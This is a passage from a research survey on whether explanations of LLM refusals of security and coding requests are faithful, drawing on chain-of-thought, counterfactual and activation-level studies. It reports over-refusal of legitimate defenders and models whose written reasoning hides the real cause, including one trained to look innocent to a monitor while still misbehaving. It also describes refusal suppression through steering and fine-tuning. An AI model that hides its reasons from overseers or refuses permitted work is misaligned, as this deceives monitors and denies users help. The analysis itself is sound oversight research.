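| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of these reductions comes from how they are calculated. Suppose the reasoning had no influence and one reply in 25 complied by chance. The standard deviation across all 25 scores would be about 0.20, but the average standard deviation within the five groups would be only 0.08, because four groups would contain only refusals. The averages therefore overstate the effect of the reasoning, especially for prompts that a model almost always refuses. But even this lopsided example produces only a 59% reduction, far less than the 93% for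 GPT-OSS-20B.

The results for individual prompts are more convincing. The DeepSeek model based on Llama wrote five chains of thought for a request to teach someone identity theft, and Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten replies from each. All ten replies complied fully for two of the chains, and all ten refused for the other three. Such a clean split is very unlikely to be chance, and the prompt and model were the same throughout, so the difference had to come from the text of the reasoning.

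This is the best evidence for the view, and it concerns actual refusals, but it doesn't show that the *reasons* in the text made the difference. To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yamaguchi and colleagues took prompts on which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. They cut the chains of thought off after the first sentence, the second sentence and so on, and let the model continue from each point. In the Llama-based model, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did.

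Those first sentences contain hardly any reasoning. When the chain of thought on identity theft opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied almost completely, with an average score of 0.98 over 15 attempts. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused all 15 times. Both sentences describe the same request, the first as the model's own problem and the second as a question from somebody else, and neither gives a reason to refuse or comply. The same openings had similar effects on the other DeepSeek model, perhaps because both had learned from the same larger model.

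So if the Llama-based model later writes that identity theft harms people, that sentence may be true and may even help the model keep to its decision, but the outcome was probably settled before the model wrote it. Barez and colleagues' distinction between causal relevance and causal dependence applies here. The chain of thought as a whole affects the decision, but the reason a reader would take from it may have come after the decision.

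GPT-OSS-20B fits the view better. Its outcomes settled gradually as it reasoned, as we would expect if it were weighing the request. It is also the only one of the four models with documented training in reasoning over safety policies. But it is also the largest, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the training made the difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test any of the leading commercial models, and their prompts covered harmful requests in general, such as fake news and drug laboratories, rather than coding work in particular.

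Another of their experiments shows how a chain of thought can affect an answer and still leave out the cause. They altered GPT-OSS-20B's activations to suppress refusal (the section on the view that explanations must come from inside the model explains how) and repeated the fentanyl request. The model reasoned that the user might be a scientist and the laboratory a research facility, and then provided a shopping guide. This reasoning may well have led to the guide. But the model reasoned that way because the researchers had changed its activations, which a reader could not have learned from the text.

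### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Most of the evidence against the view comes from decisions other than refusals. Barez and colleagues draw on several experiments in which researchers changed a prompt in a way they knew would influence the answer, then checked whether the model mentioned the change. Turpin and colleagues, for example, arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led them to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified the wrong answers in detail.

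The written reasoning of later models was better but still left out a lot. Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal computations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

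In coding, an old test file could similarly influence a refusal without the model mentioning it. We can't infer from the hint experiments how often this happens, because the hints were artificial and the models are now old. Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, also warn that such tests can make models look less faithful than they are. The experiments do establish that a detailed and coherent chain of thought can omit the factor that decided the answer.

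Researchers often assume that a model's chain-of-thought reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning, and 21.7% of them relied on this assumption. The proportion did not fall between mid-2024 and mid-2025, even as evidence against the assumption accumulated.

Another way to test written reasoning is to replace it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, wrote flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas and inserted it at the start of a model's chain of thought, as though the model had written it. The model then continued from there. They counted the model as faithful on a problem if it met two conditions:

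- Causal influence: the inserted reasoning changed the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.
- Stance consistency: the reasoning, explanation and answer all supported the same conclusion, or the model identified what had made it change its mind. This had to hold both with and without the inserted reasoning.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases failed. The models did best on legal decisions, where 70% of cases passed, and worst on writing code, where 24% did. Han and colleagues suggest that models do badly on code and mathematics because a single error makes the final answer wrong, so a model has to correct the error to finish, and often does so without mentioning it. Most failures were inconsistencies of this kind. Less often, the inserted reasoning had no influence at all.

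The 24% comes from a test in which Han and colleagues asked the models to solve programming problems, not to decide whether they should, so it isn't a finding about coding refusals. Their definition is also strict. A model that points out the inserted flaw and returns to its original conclusion still fails, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed in the end, though most developers would be pleased with that behaviour. The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. GPT-OSS-20B passed only 32% of Han and colleagues' cases, but in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment its reasoning almost completely determined whether it refused.

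Han and colleagues' results on training matter more for refusals, since they bear on the case for PurpCode. They compared versions of the same model trained in different ways. Fine-tuning on worked examples left faithfulness about the same, but adding reinforcement learning lowered it from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. They suspect the rewards caused the drop, because these mostly checked the format and the final answer. PurpCode's rewards have the same weakness, although nobody appears to have measured the effect on its refusals.

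*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a denied developer's situation, though it involved neither code nor refusals. Rastogi gave models a question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile. After a model had chosen, he asked which candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile. For example, the answer might be that a film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the original question again. For comparison, he also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

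This is much like telling a developer that nothing shows she owns the server, then seeing what happens when she proves it. In the first group of about 380 cases, from three open models, adding the missing fact changed the decision in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. The stated reason therefore seems to have had some effect, but in the great majority of cases Rastogi's choice of sentence made no difference. The result was also fragile. With six candidates instead of four, the split was 32 to 15, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With three other models, it was 10 to 6.

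In Rastogi's clearest result, an irrelevant sentence in a candidate's profile drew the model's choice to that candidate more often when the model had named the candidate (36 cases) than when it had not (9 cases). The content of the model's reason played no part in this effect. The named candidate was probably the runner-up, and any change to the input may be enough to reverse a close decision. The same could happen with a coding request. If an assistant agrees to help after a developer uploads a hosting contract, the contract may have answered the assistant's stated objection, or any extra document might have had the same effect.

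Two of Rastogi's other findings are relevant to developers who ask an assistant why it refused. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The models gave such a reason unprompted for only 21% of the questions, compared with 73% when asked for one, so many of the reasons may exist only because somebody asked. Rastogi, an independent researcher working alone with small models, concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

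A model's explanation can change while its decision stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied language models that judge which of two summaries of a document is better and explain their choice. The researchers kept the summaries the same and changed only the labels, which indicated whether a language model or an older kind of program had written each one. The labels were correct, swapped, or replaced by an impressive but meaningless badge. One measure, limited to cases in which the judge reached the same verdict with and without swapped labels, was how far the explanation moved towards what the labels suggested. They report that false labels and meaningless badges substantially affected the judges.

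Judging a summary and refusing a request are different tasks, but both involve applying general criteria to a particular text and then justifying the result. A project named "exploit-kit" or a comment reading "authorized test" could influence a coding assistant in the same way.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy. A judge first writes short notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only those notes. They report that this made the judges markedly less sensitive to labels. An assistant could similarly record what the user has asked for and what the conversation shows about permission before it considers whether to refuse. PurpCode already puts the analysis first, but that order alone doesn't guarantee much, because a single opening sentence could determine the outcome in the DeepSeek models.

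### The case for partial reasons

Defenders of written reasoning can accept most of this evidence. They argue that a chain of thought doesn't have to contain every cause to be useful. Someone monitoring a model for bad behaviour benefits if the reasoning reveals bad intentions even some of the time. Barez and colleagues accept this and recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring and communication, but they object to treating the reasoning as a sufficient explanation without checking it.

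The defenders also argue that written reasoning matters more when a task is difficult, because a model can't work through a long problem without writing down the steps. It can answer an easy question without reasoning, so what it writes there may not affect the answer. This seems plausible for coding requests. A model doesn't need to deliberate to refuse a request for ransomware, and models that write no chain of thought also refuse such requests. To decide whether a security scan is authorized, a model may have to compare the request with several files and earlier messages. Written reasons might therefore be more faithful in borderline cases, where developers most want an explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results support this only in part. The reasoning mattered most for prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, but in the Llama-based model the deciding text was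 often an opening sentence that contained no argument.

A partial explanation is more useful to a safety team looking for patterns across thousands of refusals than to a developer with one denied request, who may need the reason it leaves out.

Training could also make written reasons less informative. Baker and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues discuss, found that when they rewarded a model partly on whether its chain of thought looked innocent, it learned to write innocent reasoning and continued to misbehave. Similarly, if a company trained its assistant to give respectable reasons for refusing, readers could end up with better-written explanations but learn less from them about why the assistant refused.

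Some people defend written reasons by arguing that humans also invent explanations for their decisions, so it is unfair to demand more of a model. Barez and colleagues reply that we can check what people say against documents and other evidence, and that we can inspect a model's activations in a way we can't inspect a person's thoughts.

An experiment on coding refusals could settle much of this dispute. It would start with requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes accepts, such as a request to scan a named server, and with no separate classifier running. The researchers would collect chains of thought that end in a refusal and give a specific reason, for example that nothing shows the user controls the server. They would then leave the request alone and edit the reasoning in one of three ways:

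- reverse the stated reason, so that the text now reads that the user has shown she controls the server;
- reword the reason without changing its meaning;
- replace an unrelated sentence with another of the same length.

After each edit, the model would continue from that point many times. If the stated reason explains the refusal, reversing it should make refusals much rarer, while the other two edits should change little. If rewording has as large an effect as reversing, the decision depends on phrasing, as it did in the DeepSeek models. If none of the edits matters, the model probably decided earlier or has a second reason that is enough by itself. Repeating the test on requests without the second reason would distinguish these two possibilities. The researchers would also have to count separately the cases in which the model corrects a false edited sentence.

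That would test whether the stated reasons have an effect, but not whether they are complete. To test completeness, the researchers would add something to the project that might affect the decision, such as the old test file, and measure how often the model refuses with and without it. If the file makes refusals more common but the chains of thought rarely mention it, the written reasons omit a cause.

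Anyone with enough computing power could run this experiment on an open model. Commercial models are harder to test because, as Han and colleagues found, their providers often protect the reasoning against editing. When the researchers put the altered reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's writing. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to run the test on Claude and GPT-6 Astra themselves or give outside researchers the access to do it.

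## The view that explanations must be tested by changing the request

Outsiders usually can't edit a commercial model's reasoning, so some people test its explanations by changing their requests. They treat an explanation as a prediction about how the model will respond to the altered request. For example, if an assistant's stated reason for refusing is that nothing shows the developer owns the server, it should refuse less often when the request includes evidence of ownership. If it refuses just as often, the missing evidence probably didn't cause the refusal, even if the explanation sounded sensible.

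A counterfactual test involves changing one feature of a request and checking whether the decision changes. Anyone who can send requests can run the test, so it works on Claude and Codex as well as on open models. It also works when a classifier made the decision, because it treats everything between the request and the outcome as one system. Recourse validity relies on the same idea.

### How to run the test

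Suppose an assistant keeps refusing a developer's request for a security test of her login page. She lists the features of the request that might explain the refusals and, for each one, writes a version of it that differs only in that feature.

| Feature | Original request | Altered request |
|---|---|---|
| Security vocabulary | "Send this exploit payload" | "Send this payload" |
| Stated purpose | None | "So that we can fix it before release" |
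| Claimed authorization | None | "I own this site and may test it" |
| Target | The company's live site | A copy on her laptop |
| Code content | The project includes an old file of attack strings | The same project without that file |

She then sends every version many times, since the answers can vary, and compares the refusal rates. She has to start a new conversation for each attempt, because otherwise an earlier refusal becomes part of the input. She should alternate between the versions in case the provider updates the model halfway through. She also has to count refusals and blocks separately, and decide beforehand whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

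Testing can affect the results. Sending a hundred variations on a request for attack code might lead OpenAI to apply its stricter refusal boundary to the tester's account, so auditors would be wise to agree on the test with the provider first.

### An invented example with numbers

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Write a test that sends this exploit payload to our login form and reports whether the form rejects it," and pastes the payload below. The assistant often refuses, explaining that nothing shows she is authorized to test the site. She sends three versions of the request 20 times each.

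| Version | Refusals | Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39–78% |
| Without the word "exploit" | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8–42% |
| With "I own this site and may test it" | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34–74% |

Stating her authorization prevented one refusal at most, so the lack of that statement can't explain most of them. Deleting "exploit" prevented about eight, even though the payload was still there and the task hadn't changed, which suggests that the word had a large effect. These results don't refute every version of the assistant's explanation. A claim of ownership isn't proof, so she should also try attaching the hosting contract.

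Twenty runs are too few to measure the word's effect precisely. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 62 percentage points. If the word made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one she saw would still appear in about 2% of such experiments. And if she tested all five features in her list, she would be more likely to find a gap that large by chance in at least one of them. The simplest correction for this requires a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Hers doesn't meet that threshold, so she should repeat the comparison with fresh runs.

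The authorization result is even less precise, compatible with anything from 33 points fewer refusals to 24 points more. That range rules out a decisive effect but not a useful one. She would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%.

A second reason for refusing could also hide the effect of authorization, as in the toy policy. The word "exploit" may keep the refusal rate high whatever she claims about ownership. She should therefore add the authorization sentence to the version without that word and see whether the refusal rate falls clearly below 20%.

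### Security terms and stated permission in real requests

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 2,390 single-message conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams at this event defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. The models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Overall, they refused 291 of the requests (12.2%).

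| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Containing one of 11 security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Containing none of these terms | 11.2% |
| Mentioning authorization or the competition | 21.8% |
| Not mentioning either | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
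| Log analysis | 0% |

The rates also differed by model, from 6.6% for Llama to 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that offensive vocabulary drives refusals, but their comparison doesn't separate vocabulary from task. They describe the requests with and without the terms as semantically equivalent, yet they didn't compare two versions of the same request. The published percentages imply that about 120 requests happened to contain a listed term and about 2,270 didn't, and the students wrote them for different tasks. Someone who types "payload" is probably doing different work from someone who wants help reading a log. One of the 11 terms, "exploit", is also one of the words used to assign requests to the vulnerability assessment category.

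The method of counting refusals makes this worse. A program searched the responses for certain phrases and counted any match as a refusal. The phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which might easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. Such errors would be most common for requests that contain security terms. When three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program had found 50%. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) also describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but its count includes deflections and vague answers.

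Another of their results suggests that the listed words explain only a few of the refusals. Whether a request contained a listed term or an authorization statement predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. This makes sense, because the percentages imply that about seven in eight refusals were of requests containing none of the 11 terms. An embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the whole text, reached 0.83. Campbell and colleagues infer that the models react to a request's overall similarity to harmful ones. That may be right, but an embedding captures both the task and the wording, so we can't tell from its success which of them matters.

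Their surprising finding about authorization has slightly better evidence. When they used a language model to remove the authorization statements from requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them. In the paper's example, a student wanted a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. Llama refused when he mentioned a "cybersecurity competition try-out" and the training of "our cyber athletes". It fully answered the rewritten version, which mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" and "our skills". Since the rewrite changed several phrases and still referred to a contest, we can't tell which change mattered.

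Chance could also account for part of the fall. The paper describes the rewritten requests as ones that the models had refused. If the researchers retested only those, the refusal rate could only go down, because requests that the models had accepted by chance were never tried again. Sending the original wording again would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both a security term and an authorization statement, is even weaker evidence, because it appears to come from about ten requests.

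In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed the wording. They asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to repair 59 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. It produced usable patches for 32 of them when the request used ordinary code-review wording, 13 when the request added that this was an authorized security review, and 8 when it used professional security terms. "Usable" means that a program could extract a patch from the answer, so some of the missing patches may have been badly formatted answers rather than refusals. Even so, the difference is large and can't come from the task, and it fits Campbell and colleagues' finding that stating authorization can backfire.

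The wording had much less effect on whether the model answered simpler questions. When Li and colleagues asked it to detect, classify or locate a vulnerability, about 97% of its answers were usable across the three wordings. So a phrase that greatly affects whether the model writes code to fix a flaw can have almost no effect on whether it says what the flaw is.

A request's stated purpose can also affect whether a model complies. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) wrote a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the audit logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the actions were identical. Linder and colleagues argue that models should instead judge the technical content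 of a request, since an attacker can write any introduction. By that standard, the acceptance looks like the mistake, because their experts thought that legitimate users would rarely ask for those actions. A counterfactual test like this one shows that the introduction changed the outcome, but it can't determine which outcome was correct.

### Scoring every word

Hand-written pairs test only the features that somebody thought of. Attribution methods instead give every part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest is token ablation, which removes or masks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

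score of a token = P(refusal with the token) − P(refusal without it)

In the invented example, "exploit" scores 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

Ablation underestimates the influence of words that have overlapping effects. Suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time when it contains neither "payload" nor "shellcode", 50% of the time when it contains either word, and 60% of the time when it contains both. Deleting one of the two words lowers the refusal rate by only 10 points, although together they raise it by 50. A method called SHAP averages a word's effect over the different orders in which the words could be added. Each word adds 40 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each scores 25, and the scores add up to the full 50. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra token, so in practice SHAP has to estimate the scores from a sample.

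Integrated gradients, another common method, adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. This method and word scores derived from activations both require access to the network's calculations, so outsiders can't use them on Claude.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using harmless requests that sound dangerous. SHAP identified the trigger words with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for ablation. However, accuracy was measured against words that annotators had marked as likely to cause a refusal. A method that highlighted "bomb" would score well even if the model had reacted to something else, so these figures measure how plausible the explanations are more than how faithful they are.

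Their attempts to reduce refusals come closer to a causal test. The model answered 91.6% of the harmless requests at first, 93.0% when told to ignore the words that SHAP had flagged, and 98.7% when another model rephrased the requests to avoid them. But the model may not have ignored the words when told to, and rephrasing changes much more than one word, so it remains unclear how much the flagged words themselves contributed to the refusals.

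In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that safety training may explain why one word has so much influence. They divided typical training responses into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the harm. They then trained several small open models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, varying only which parts of the safety responses they kept. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmless but alarming requests and two sets of harmful ones.

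| Safety responses in training | Harmless requests answered (XSTest, OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Rationale only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Statement and rationale | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |

The model trained on both parts declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and added that it couldn't help with anything potentially harmful. The model trained only on rationales gave instructions.

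Kim and Kim then used ablation to find which words the two models depended on. They measured how much removing each token changed the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response, and judged by hand what kind of token had mattered. With rationale-only training, the influential tokens carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 XSTest cases. With training on both parts, they did so in only 7. In 48 of the other cases, the influential tokens were risky-sounding words, and in 24 they were words that Kim and Kim classed as meaningless. These scores measure uncertainty about the first word, which is related to refusal but not the same as it.

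They also tried to create a trigger word deliberately by adding refusal statements to the rationale-only training data, but only for the roughly 51 requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%, while its answers to requests with most of the other words changed little. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance with requests about money fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen.

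This is good evidence that training can tie refusals to particular words, because Kim and Kim controlled the training data. But they used general questions and small models, so we can't infer how much a word like "exploit" influences Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The balloon answer shows why someone might distrust written reasons, since the stated reason was potential harm but the likely trigger was the phrase "blow up".

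### When the input is code

A sentence usually still makes sense after losing a word, but a program may stop working after losing a single bracket. If a model stops refusing once the bracket is gone, it may be because the code no longer works as an exploit or because the model rarely saw such broken code in training, so we learn little about the bracket itself. Other deletions leave a program that runs but does something else. For example, removing the line that checks a password turns an ordinary login page into a security hole.

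*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a method called CodeQ. To explain why a model wrote a particular token, CodeQ looks for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce the same prediction. It starts with an empty input and repeatedly adds back whichever earlier token most increases the probability of that output. Khati and colleagues first trained the model on inputs with tokens missing at random, so that incomplete code would no longer be unusual for it. They then used the program's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, to group the tokens into categories such as conditionals, loops and comments, and combined the results from thousands of outputs.

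The typical probability attached to a single token was below 0.012, while most categories scored 0.06 to 0.07. Grouping also roughly halved the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the results are. This drop is weak evidence for Khati and colleagues' view that the categories capture real structure, because sorting items into fewer groups usually lowers entropy and can never increase it. They also tested CodeQ with 37 researchers and students. For code completion, the tokens that CodeQ selected barely overlapped with those that participants thought had mattered (0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1).

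CodeQ explains the code a model writes, not its refusals, and Khati and colleagues applied it to small models they could retrain. The retraining is a drawback because the explanation then describes an altered model. But the idea of grouping tokens is useful for studying refusals. A tester could treat each comment, name, text string, function or file as one unit and edit it while leaving the program intact. She might rename "run_exploit" to "run_check" everywhere, which doesn't affect what the program does. She could then restore the name and replace the function's contents with harmless code. The model was reacting to the name if only the renaming lowers the refusal rate, and to what the function did if only the harmless code does. The developer with the stalled security scan could start by removing one file at a time.

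Code pairs that differ in only one important respect are hard to write, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published thousands of samples that could help. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces the Deception Benchmark, which includes 6,988 code-level samples that come in vulnerable and safe versions, with a subtle fix as the difference. In another 2,707 samples, the code stays the same but the deployment differs. For example, a network rule may block an attack that the code alone would allow. A tester could attach each version to the same request for an exploit and compare the refusal rates.

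The benchmark tests whether models can recognise vulnerable code, not whether they refuse to work on it. AWS withholds the labels, so a tester would have to work out which version is vulnerable. If a model refused both versions equally often, it might have failed to notice the fix. When AWS asked 12 models directly whether code was vulnerable, they wrongly flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. According to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, the models struggled most when the protection lay outside the code.

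### Objections and replies

Critics of counterfactual tests point out that changing only one thing is almost impossible. Deleting "exploit" also makes the request shorter and vaguer, and may make its author sound less experienced. Defenders usually reply that a tester can make the same change in several ways and include control edits. For example, the tester could replace "exploit" with "attack", delete a neutral word of similar length, and resend the original. If the refusal rate falls only when the security term disappears, length and chance become unlikely explanations. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences served this purpose.

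Features can also interact, as the wording and the task apparently did in Li and colleagues' study. Testing features in combination reveals this, but the number of requests grows quickly. Five features with two versions each produce 32 combinations, or 640 requests if each combination is run 20 times. A tester can send fewer requests by combining only the features that seem likely to interact. Li and colleagues did this in another experiment, which tested four levels of security terminology, each with and without an authorization statement.

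The objection that a test on one request doesn't reveal a general rule is correct, but a developer whose request was denied needs an explanation of only that request. A safety team or an auditor needs to repeat the test on many different requests, and running one request 1,000 times cannot replace running 50 requests 20 times each. The average across requests can still mislead, because a word that raises the refusal rate for half the requests and lowers it equally for the other half would appear to have no effect.

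A harder complaint to answer is that these tests find which part of a request matters but don't explain *why* it matters. "Exploit" might cause refusals because the model uses information about what an exploit can do, or because it has learned to refuse when the word appears. Testing more pairs of requests can help distinguish these explanations. If "code that takes advantage of the flaw" causes as many refusals as "exploit", the meaning probably matters. If "exploit the cache to speed this up" also causes refusals, the word itself probably matters too. But both requests could cause refusals, and a tester who sees only the outputs can't observe the computation that connects the word to the refusal.

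## The view that explanations must come from inside the model

Counterfactual tests can show that the word "exploit" makes an assistant more likely to refuse, but not how the word leads to the refusal. Two models could refuse the same requests for different reasons. They would differ only in the computation between the request and the first word of the reply, so some researchers argue that an explanation has to come from that computation.

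Anyone who has an open model's weights can record its activations as it processes a request. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. These lists are the activations, and the model's choice of next word depends entirely on them. A full record would have included the change that Yamaguchi and colleagues made inside GPT-OSS-20B, which did not appear in the model's chain of thought. But the record for even a short request can contain millions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to find patterns in it that people can understand, then check that the model relies on them.

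### A direction for refusal

The simplest such pattern is the refusal direction, a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ. To find it, researchers collect two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, used 180 of each, taking the harmful ones from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. They recorded the activations just after the end of the user's message, where the model is about to begin its reply, and averaged each set separately. The direction r is the difference between the two averages:

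r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Projecting a new request onto this direction gives it a score. If x is the request's activation, then:

score = (x · r) / |r|

Here x · r means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |r| is the length of r.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the harmful average is (5, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 0), so r is (4, 3) and its length is 5. A request to scan a named server has the activation (3, 2), so it scores (3 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 3.6. The harmful average scores 5.8 and the harmless average 0.8, so the request falls just on the harmful side of the midpoint, 3.3. If deleting an old test file lowered the score to 1.5, the file would be a likely cause of the higher score.

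Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing open models' activations along such a direction could suppress refusals of harmful requests or cause refusals of harmless ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues made this kind of change to GPT-OSS-20B. Later work usually starts from the refusal direction because the 2024 result showed that the direction can affect what a model does and isn't merely correlated with it.

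The score itself explains much less. In the toy policy, a request might score highly because it asks for an exploit, because nothing shows who owns the server, or for both reasons, and the score doesn't show which. The direction also captures every consistent difference between the two sets of requests. If the harmful set mentions hacking and the harmless set consists of recipes and essay questions, a request for help with a legitimate penetration test could score highly because of its topic.

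The score also depends on where researchers take the reading. Siu and colleagues' procedure produces five candidate directions for every layer of the model, and they must select one. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that readings from the end of the prompt, or averaged over the whole text, were not enough to detect jailbreaks reliably.

### More than one direction

A coding assistant may decline to test "the server" because the request is dangerous or because it doesn't know which server the user means. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 sets of requests to find out whether such cases look the same inside a model. Some sets concerned crime or hate speech, others contained requests that were incomplete or that the model couldn't fulfill, and one contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They calculated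 a separate direction for each set and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions for unsafe requests resembled each other more than they resembled those for incomplete or unsupported requests. Yet when Joad and colleagues pushed the activations along any of the 11 directions, the effect on the refusal rate was nearly the same, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

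Removing the safety direction revealed a larger difference. Refusals on safety grounds mostly disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that one direction was too simple a description, because every model tested had groups of up to five independent directions that all controlled refusal.

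A developer might therefore be able to tell what kind of refusal she received by comparing the request's scores on several directions. But Joad and colleagues found that a push along any of 11 directions can produce a refusal, so a successful push doesn't show which direction caused an ordinary refusal. They also estimated each direction from only 32 requests of each type, and the sets of requests differed in topic as well as in the grounds for declining.

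### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models represent harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow. In some cases, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction and pushing them along the refusal direction had opposite effects on whether the model refused.

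This distinction would help a safety team investigating why a model refused to run a harmless security scan. If the model had represented the scan as harmful, the team would need to correct that representation. If it had represented the scan as harmless and refused anyway, more training on what counts as harmful might not help.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found a similar gap in models handling coding requests. They fine-tuned three open models on 300 examples of compliance with harmful requests, as a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service might. Afterwards, the models complied with about 97% to 98% of 198 harmful cybersecurity requests. Tian and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones. In the later layers, the probes achieved an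 AUROC above 0.97, almost the same as before the fine-tuning.

So the altered models still contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it no longer led to refusals. This doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived, because Tian and colleagues trained new probes for the altered models. A probe can also succeed by using any consistent difference between the harmful and harmless requests, including vocabulary. But the result does show that representing a request as harmful can't be the whole reason a model refuses it, since the altered models also represented requests they accepted as harmful.

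### Breaking a refusal into features

A direction combines everything that separates two sets of requests. A sparse autoencoder tries to break activations down into smaller parts that people can name. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. Training minimises a quantity of this form:

(activation − reconstruction)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

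The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers usually label it by examining the texts that activate it. One feature might be labeled "requests about malware" and another "corporate emails".

Joad and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to their 11 types of request and found a core of features that many types of refusal shared, plus others specific to a subject or style. This could explain why such different directions had similar effects, because pushing along any of them would affect the shared core.

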